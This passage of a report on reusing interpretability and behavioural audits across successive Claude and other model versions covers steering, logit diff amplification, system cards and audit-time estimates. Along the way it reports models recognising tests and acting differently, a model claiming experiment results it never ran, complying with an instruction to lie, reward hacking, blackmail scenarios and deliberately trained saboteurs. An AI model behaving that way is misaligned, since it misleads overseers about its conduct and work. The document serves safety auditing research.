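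To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, the researchers steered against 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Four were features from the comparison, six were other dictionary features, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. Without steering, the model took no misaligned action on any of 100 honeypot prompts, and it said it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time. When the researchers suppressed these directions, the model's most common failure was to comply with harmful instructions or go along with a leading scenario. Anthropic concluded that its tests may systematically underestimate the risk of damaging actions in real use.

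Comparing the snapshots gave the researchers directions for steering the model, but it didn't reveal a problem they hadn't suspected. They had already seen the model mention tests more often as training went on.

This finding also makes test scores harder to compare across versions. If a new version identifies more tests as tests than the previous one did, it can score better without behaving better in real use.

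### Amplifying the difference from an older model

Anthropic also compared Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier generation, Claude Sonnet 4, but through the models' outputs. It used logit diff amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire described in 2025. At each step, the method takes the logits of both models for the next token and computes

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}\right).$$

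Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, and $\alpha = -1$ gives the old one. A positive $\alpha$ exaggerates whatever changed between them. Suppose the old model gives a certain token a probability of 0.1 percent and the new model gives it 1 percent, while the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. With $\alpha = 1$ the token's probability rises to about 9 percent, and with $\alpha = 2$ to about 51 percent. An auditor can then find a rare new behaviour in a handful of samples, when it might otherwise take hundreds.

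On the honeypots, the amplified model wrote more often, and earlier in its replies, that it was being tested. In one scenario, emails gave the model a chance to alter or delete files in its own interest. The unamplified Sonnet 4.5 began to analyse the business problem, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to put it under pressure. Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise some tests without mentioning it.

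The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes offered a "reality check" when a user made a factual mistake. The researchers attribute this to the training that had reduced sycophancy, and they warn that more of it could make the model rude. Nobody deploys the amplified model, so its behaviour shows the direction of a change but not how often users will see it.

The method subtracts logits token by token, so the two models need a common vocabulary but not the same internal coordinates. It can therefore compare two generations even if the developer pretrained them separately, though it doesn't show which features changed.

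### Later Claude models

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again reported on the features that changed most. Researchers inspected them by hand and found nothing especially concerning. They compared checkpoints from Opus 4.6's own post-training, not Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, so a harmful feature that was equally active at both checkpoints would not have made their list, even if Opus 4.5 had lacked it.

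The analysis of Claude Mythos Preview also covered only one model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a post-training snapshot. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers used gradients to estimate which features had influenced the model's behaviour. This can help explain why the model did something worrying, but it doesn't show whether an earlier model would have done it for the same reason.

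More recently Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of the model learns to turn an activation into text and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). During the audit of Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention it.

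Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes how a Claude-based investigator used this tool to read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. In one coding session, the model had no way to run code, yet it reported that its second strategy had won "in my runs". The descriptions of its activations at those words indicated that it was inventing the experiment. Claude grouped such findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

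Anthropic judged the patterns consistent with those in earlier models and saw no sign of significant misalignment. This comparison across generations is loose because the researchers compared descriptions of problems rather than features or activations, and different mechanisms could produce similar patterns. All the activations came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, so applying the findings to the released model assumes that later training did not change them.

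The nearest thing to a numerical comparison of internals across generations came with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The shares of transcripts at or above that score appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by cheema (2026), a LessWrong post that quotes the Mythos 5.2 card:

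| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic can apply this measure to models of any architecture because it compares scores rather than activations. But the scores depend on the tool used to read the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each model they studied. If Anthropic did the same here, part of the rise could come from a more sensitive autoencoder.

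In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without an estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 show one way to measure the effect.

OpenAI's system cards put more weight on behaviour and written reasoning. The alignment chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users about code or behaves badly in realistic work environments. The next chapter covers how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour, including whether the model can control its written reasoning or evade the monitor. No heading in either chapter mentions activations. However, OpenAI's researchers did compare features before and after fine-tuning when they studied emergent misalignment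 in GPT-4o.

### Old tests on new models

For most questions, developers compare versions by giving them the same tests. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 used about 2,100 written instructions for test scenarios. Two investigator models each worked through all of them, for about 4,100 investigations in total. Anthropic reports the same number for each earlier model it compared. Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5, but less than Mythos 5.

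Newer versions get worse in some respects. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. For instance, it sometimes complied when a system prompt told it to claim the moon landing was faked, because it judged the lie harmless. It was also the first model since Opus 4.7 with a clear tendency to grade bad behaviour more leniently when told that Claude was responsible, though the difference was only 0.1 points out of 10.

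Other releases had similar setbacks. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 by most measures of alignment but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, that model did slightly worse than the older Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour. A developer that reused the older model's results without retesting would have missed these changes.

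The tests change too, and a score from an old version of a test can mislead. Anthropic updated the software for a multimodal virology test and ran the older models again:

| Model | Score on the old version | Score on the updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5.1 | not reported | 0.58 |

Someone who compared the new model's 0.58 with Mythos 5's old score would think the new model had improved, but on the updated test it scored slightly lower than Mythos 5. Although Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, they are as large as the gaps between the models. Reusing an old model's audit therefore depends partly on keeping that model available, so that auditors can run it on new tests.

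### When a version gets fewer tests

The clearest example of a reduced assessment is Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025 as an incremental update to Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) sets out the rule that allowed this. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, a model needed a comprehensive assessment of catastrophic risks only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. It counted as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions:

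1. On automated tests in risky domains, it showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other work to draw out its abilities had accumulated.

Opus 4.1 met neither, so the policy required no new tests, but Anthropic voluntarily ran automated ones. It also ran a shortened set of its usual tests for harmful requests, in English only, and a "lightweight" check of alignment. Anthropic says it kept the alignment check light because it had built the model in a way that should leave the model's behaviour largely unchanged.

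Even in the lightweight check, an auditing agent based on Opus 4 held 1,160 simulated conversations with each of three models, starting from 290 scenarios. Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25 percent less often than Opus 4. Anthropic saw no significant difference in how often the two attempted blackmail in a scenario designed to provoke it. Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in a task instead of solving it. It also seemed slightly more likely to suspect that it was being tested.

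These results support the expectation that little had changed, but they cover only behaviour. Anthropic reported no comparison of the two models' activations, although such comparisons are easiest for incremental updates.

The rule compared each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, rather than the last one released. This was a strength because a fixed reference catches small gains that add up, just as it catches gradual changes in a feature. If each version had 1.4 times the effective compute of the one before, the fifth would pass the fourfold limit. The six-month limit would also force a new assessment if the compute estimates were too low.

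The rule measured only capability, so it could miss a model that had become more deceptive or sycophantic without becoming more capable. It would probably not have required new tests for an update like OpenAI's sycophantic one to GPT-4o, which changed how the model treated users. The European Union's exemption for "similarly safe" models also relies partly on benchmark results.

Anthropic did not always use the exemption. Sonnet 4.5 also fell below the "notably more capable" limit, but the company ran a broad set of automated evaluations anyway to confirm that the model didn't need stricter safeguards. It took the cautious approach of counting the scores of every snapshot it tested, because different snapshots did better in different domains.

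### Updating a standing risk report

Anthropic says it now periodically publishes a risk report on all its models and uses each new system card to explain how the new model changes the latest report's conclusions. The August 2026 report covers models as of July 15, and the Mythos 5.1 card updates it. For a model that doesn't push the frontier, Anthropic may still leave out expensive studies if it thinks the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. These include uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task.

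The company also spends less time examining whether a model has a dangerous ability if it already has protections against that ability. It had treated earlier models as able to help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, and it applied matching protections to Mythos 5.1 without determining whether the new model could do so. Reusing this assumption is safer than reusing a finding that a model is harmless, because if the assumption is wrong, the result is an unnecessary restriction.

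Anthropic also carries over reassuring conclusions. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its current models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour broadly and that nobody has noticed. One of the four supporting claims is that experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely. The other three concern experiments with deliberately harmful training, the current models' own training, and their alignment assessments.

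The argument from experience is reasonable if nobody has found such misalignment in earlier models after long use. But it isn't independent of the alignment assessments if those earlier models passed similar tests. A flaw that the tests can't detect would be missing from both the earlier record and the new assessment. The argument would also be weaker if capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, a possibility the report includes in its list of limitations.

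The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews these cards, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that updating a standing assessment makes it easy to accept a long series of small increases (Mowshowitz, 2026). In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on biological research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk.

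Mowshowitz agrees with that decision, but he objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what kind of result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that the method would identify a dangerous model in advance. A limit set before the test, like the old fourfold rule, is cruder but harder to relax as the numbers rise.

### Which versions share a base model?

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the clearest case of two products that share a model, since their weights are identical and only their safeguards differ. The previous release had the same relationship, so Anthropic inferred from its tests of Mythos 5 that Fable 5 would be about equally well aligned. Reusing test results between products with the same weights is the safest kind of reuse for conclusions about the model itself.

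When Fable 5.1's safeguards block a request, another model can take over the conversation. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 took over after blocks related to cybersecurity, and Opus 5 after those related to biology or AI research. Anthropic repeated a smaller version of its behavioural audit on the full system, with about 720 investigations per model. Handing conversations to other models made the results slightly worse on several measures. An audit of Fable's weights would have missed this decline because it came from the other models' behaviour.

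Public evidence on whether successive versions share a base model is mostly indirect. Anthropic calls Opus 4.1 an updated version of Opus 4 and expected similar behaviour because of how it had built the model, which suggests further training of the same base. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on web text collected up to July 2025, two months after Sonnet 4 came out. It could have trained an existing model further on the newer text or pretrained a new one.

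The same uncertainty applies to the newest models. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 a new large language model and gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2026, the month Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the next release as an upgrade that produces text up to 30 percent faster. The speedup could come from a change in architecture or from better software for running the same one.

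Before choosing a way to compare Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5.1, an outside auditor needs to know whether training for 5.2 started from 5.1's weights. Developers could include this information in each system card, along with whether the architecture or tokenizer changed.

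## How much audit time can reuse save?

In the work on crosscoders, carried probes and shared dictionaries described so far, nobody timed an audit with reuse against the same audit without it. Researchers usually report computing time and accuracy, but not how long people spent. Any figure for the time saved is therefore an estimate.

The available figures for staff time vary enormously. The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case spent about four person-months on it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave one researcher two hours to judge five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of the variants to sabotage Anthropic's work, but had not trained them to hide it. The researcher classified all five correctly, using about 2,100 transcripts of simulated conversations and tasks that an auditing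 agent had already produced. Both exercises dealt with behaviour, so neither shows how long an interpretability audit takes.

### A simple time model

Suppose stage $i$ of the predecessor's audit took $t_i$ weeks of staff time, and auditors have to redo a share $r_i$ of it for the successor. If the comparison between the two models takes $C$ weeks, the new audit takes

$$T_{\text{new}} = C + \sum_i r_i\,t_i.$$

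$C$ includes the time spent checking that the old tools still work and sifting out false positives. Reuse saves time only if $C$ is smaller than the time it avoids, which is $\sum_i (1 - r_i)\,t_i$.

The table works through an invented 12-week audit. The successor here is the old model after further training, which is the easiest case.

| Stage | Full audit (weeks) | Share to redo | With reuse (weeks) |
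|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dictionary | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Label the features | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Find features that bear on safety | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Test them causally | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Draw conclusions | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Comparison, checks and sifting | none | none | 1.1 |
| **Total** | **12** | | **7.0** |

Reuse cuts the time for dictionary building and labelling by 85 percent, but it cuts the time for the whole audit by only 42 percent. Causal tests and conclusions take four weeks either way, so the audit would take at least four weeks even if the comparison took no time and everything else carried over perfectly. Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a program can't save more time than that part took.

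After reuse, most further savings have to come from the stages it doesn't shorten. Halving the remaining labelling time would save 0.3 weeks, while cutting causal testing by a third would save a week.

The saving also shrinks if auditors periodically repeat the full audit to catch changes that the comparisons missed. If every third version gets a full audit, three versions take 7 + 7 + 12 = 26 weeks instead of 36, a saving of 28 percent.

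### Building the dictionary

When a model is trained further, its old dictionary may need only a small repair. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues repaired theirs with 0.6 percent of the tokens they used to train a new one. The table uses a higher share, 0.1, because people would still have to check the repaired features.

If the developer pretrained the successor separately, auditors can attach it to a frozen dictionary. In the *SharedSAE* experiments, attaching a model with about a billion parameters took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU and used about 4 million aligned text positions. Attaching Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture, took 67 minutes. Some of the extra time probably came from training it alongside four other models instead of three.

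Attaching a model is fast, but training a new dictionary for it might be just as fast. An attached model needs its own encoder and decoder, which are as large as those in a dedicated dictionary of the same width. Attaching a model therefore mainly saves labeling work, since the features keep their existing descriptions.

A developer also has to train the shared dictionary first. Training it on the original four models reportedly took about four hours, but the log shows 62 passes over the data at about 11 minutes each, which would be more than 11 hours. All the experiments, including failed and exploratory runs, took about 260 GPU-hours. A developer could spread compute like this over many releases.

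These training times don't include running the models to collect activations. *SPARC* (2025), an earlier method for training one dictionary on several models, also needed much less time for training than for collecting activations. A developer can save some of that work by storing the predecessor's activations on a fixed body of text and then running only the successor on it.

A crosscoder for two models with different architectures costs more. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed two days and 96 GPU-hours to collect activations and train their first such crosscoder, or $288 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Training one for a frontier model would cost much more.

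A crosscoder that takes two days of computing time delays the audit by two days, but staff don't have to monitor it throughout. If building a dictionary takes three weeks of staff time, people probably spend most of it choosing layers, tuning settings and fixing failed runs. Much of what they learn carries over to a similar successor model, even when the dictionary doesn't.

### Labels are cheap to write

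Automation has already removed most of the cost of writing labels. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. The price depends heavily on which model writes the labels. For another set of GPT-2 features, *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates $65 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o.

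Testing labels costs more than writing them without tests. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) proposes a label, tests it on new examples and revises it, repeating this cycle four times. This costs 34 times as much as writing one untested label, but still only $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o-mini. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) estimates $0.0235 for a single untested label from GPT-5.2. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports $0.39 to $1.70 per feature for an agent that also steers with the feature to check its causal effect.

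The table applies these prices to a dictionary of 65,536 features, the size that Wu and Che use.

| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| Label with four rounds of testing, GPT-4o-mini | $0.006 | about $390 |
| One untested label, GPT-5.2 | $0.0235 | about $1,540 |
| Label with four rounds of testing, frontier model | up to $0.13 | up to about $8,500 |
| Label with testing and steering | $0.39 to $1.70 | about $25,600 to $111,400 |

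Reusing simple labels therefore saves little money. Reusing labels that an agent has tested by steering could save a lot, especially for large dictionaries. Testing every label this way would cost between $0.8 million and $3.6 million for a dictionary with 2.1 million features, like the one OpenAI used to study emergent misalignment. But auditors can't simply carry over the steering results, because a feature's effect may differ in the successor.

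Few audits need a tested label for every feature. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* describes a method that estimates which features matter most for a model's answer to a prompt, then labels at most 100 of them. In Llama-3.2-1B, an average prompt activates features 4,188 times, so this cuts the labelling for one prompt by a factor of about 42. An auditor can also use this method in an audit that reuses nothing from an earlier model.

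### Checking labels takes longer

The comparison methods suggest that only a small share of features would need entirely new labels after fine-tuning. At most one percent of features were exclusive to Claude 3 Sonnet or its base model, and Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder flagged only 0.2 percent as exclusive to the Gemma chat model.

But a share of 0.01 for labelling would be too optimistic. Further training can also change when a shared feature is active, so auditors have to check the old labels of shared features too. The share of 0.2 in the example allows for rechecking the labels that the earlier conclusions relied on, along with a sample of the others.

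Auditors can also reuse a label only if it was good to begin with. In the shared dictionary, 17 percent of features had a label that passed the clarity test in at least one of the four original models. Writing a separate label from each model's examples and keeping the clearest raised this to 30 percent. Most features would therefore lack a reliable description even if every good label transferred perfectly.

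Reusing a label saves auditors from writing a new one, but to check whether it fits the new model, they still have to collect fresh examples of text that activates the feature. *FADE* (2025), which introduced the clarity test, estimates that collecting such examples for all its experiments took 4,920 GPU-hours, or about $4,900 at its assumed price of $1 per hour.

### What the comparison adds

Sifting through candidate features can take more staff time than the rest of the comparison. If an auditor spends 15 minutes on each one, reading examples and trying some steering, the 134 features flagged in the Gemma chat model would take about 34 hours. Little of that time would be wasted, because almost all of those features were real differences.

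The comparison of Llama with Qwen was less efficient. Automatic filtering left 251 of the features exclusive to Qwen, which an auditor would need 63 hours to review at the same rate. The researchers presented four of them as clear steering results, so each such finding would take about 16 hours.

An agent could screen the features first. At $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, testing all 251 would cost about $100 to $430. People would still have to check the features it flags as important and a sample of those it rejects.

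If auditors train several crosscoders to catch narrow features that a single run misses, each extra run produces thousands more features to label and sift. Even at an assumed one cent per query, the 500,000 queries that Jiralerspong and Bricken sent Claude for each comparison would cost $5,000, far more than the computing would.

Checking old probes is much quicker, since it takes a few hundred to a few thousand labelled prompts and one new logistic regression. Transferring a refusal direction to a separately trained model also takes little work, but it saves almost no time, because Armstrong and colleagues could build a new one just as well from the same few prompts.

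### Three kinds of successor

The time saved by reuse depends mainly on whether the successor started from the predecessor's weights. The table extends the same invented audit to two harder cases. The shares are guesses based on the evidence about which tools still work on the successor.

| Stage | Further training (weeks) | New pretraining run, similar design (weeks) | New architecture (weeks) |
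|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dictionary | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Label the features | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Find features that bear on safety | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Test them causally | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Draw conclusions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Comparison, checks and sifting | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| **Total** | **7.0** | **10.0** | **11.5** |
| **Saving compared with 12 weeks** | **42%** | **17%** | **4%** |

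When a new version comes from further training of the same weights, auditors can run the old tools unchanged and use comparisons that take little compute, such as subtracting one model's activations from the other's. The saving could exceed 42 percent after a short round of reinforcement learning that barely changes activations. It would be smaller after broad post-training that turns a base model into an assistant, because that changes which features matter for behaviours such as refusal.

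After a new pretraining run, auditors need an activation map, a shared dictionary or a crosscoder, and each takes time to build and check. They can keep some labels, but they must recheck which features the successor uses and what those features do. In this example, reuse avoids 3.7 weeks of work, but the comparison adds almost half that time back.

A new architecture adds engineering work. Auditors may have to align different tokenizers, decide which layers correspond and rewrite the software that reads activations. If the old causal tests removed particular attention heads and the new model has something else in place of most attention layers, the auditors also have to design new tests. Causal testing may then take longer than the original three weeks, which would make $r_i$ greater than 1 in the formula.

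In the example, reuse saves three weeks less when the new model comes from a new pretraining run instead of further training. Changing the architecture as well reduces the saving by another week and a half. The smaller effect of architecture fits the evidence from shared dictionaries, where a model with mostly linear attention attached nearly as well as more conventional ones. But the remaining saving of half a week out of 12 is too small to rely on, because reuse would take longer than starting again if sifting took three days longer than expected.

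A developer might still compare the two models in that case, because the comparison can reveal a difference that nobody would have looked for in the successor alone. The comparison would then be an extra safety check, and the developer shouldn't count on it to save time.

### When a fresh audit gets cheaper too

Automation makes reuse easier, but it also shortens the work that reuse is meant to avoid. Suppose automated tools cut the five stages of a fresh audit to 1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 1 weeks, for a total of 5.5. They also cut the comparison from 1.1 weeks to 0.6. With the shares for further training, the audit with reuse takes

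$$0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.3 \text{ weeks}.$$

The saving falls from 5 weeks to 1.2 weeks, or from 42 to 22 percent. For a separately pretrained successor, reuse would save only about one week of work, so the audit would take longer overall if the comparison took more than a week. Reusing old results across a large change makes less sense as fresh audits get faster.

Auditing agents don't yet remove the need for people. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* names researchers' time as a main obstacle to auditing more models. The company had an investigator agent look for the goal that a model was trained to conceal, a task it had earlier given to human teams. A single agent found the goal 13 percent of the time. Running many agents and combining their findings raised this to 42 percent.

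Much of the difficulty seems to be recognising the right answer. If runs were independent, at least one of ten would give a correct answer $1 - 0.87^{10}$, or 75 percent, of the time. But that saves time only if someone can tell which answer is correct. Another of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten implanted behaviours by searching broadly, but left people many worrying transcripts to review.

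Interpretability tools were important for winning the hidden-goal game, which suggests that giving an agent a ready-made dictionary could save it time. Results on AuditBench, the set of 56 models with implanted behaviours, are less encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent that could only chat with a model identified its hidden behaviour about 37 percent of the time. The best tools, which generated varied prompts without access to the model's internals, raised this to above 50 percent. An agent was counted as successful if any of up to ten guesses was right, so in practice someone would have to check up to ten guesses per model.

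Labelled features did help in some cases. One AuditBench model subtly argues against AI regulation, and an agent limited to chat never detected this in some versions of the model. When the agent received a list of the features most active on 50 ordinary prompts, it used labels such as "regulatory frameworks" to work out what to test. But such lists also contain many irrelevant features, and agents sometimes followed false leads. They also often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. A reused dictionary therefore won't shorten an automated audit much unless the agent can tell which features matter.

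The two-hour audit of the sabotaging models also depended on a human researcher. On its own, the auditing agent exposed only one of the three models. It had nearly always flagged the other two models' sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher recovered the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

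Using an existing model as the reference would have made the saboteurs easier to find. All three scored clearly worse than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the two harmless variants did too, so a person would still have had to work out which of the five models were dangerous.
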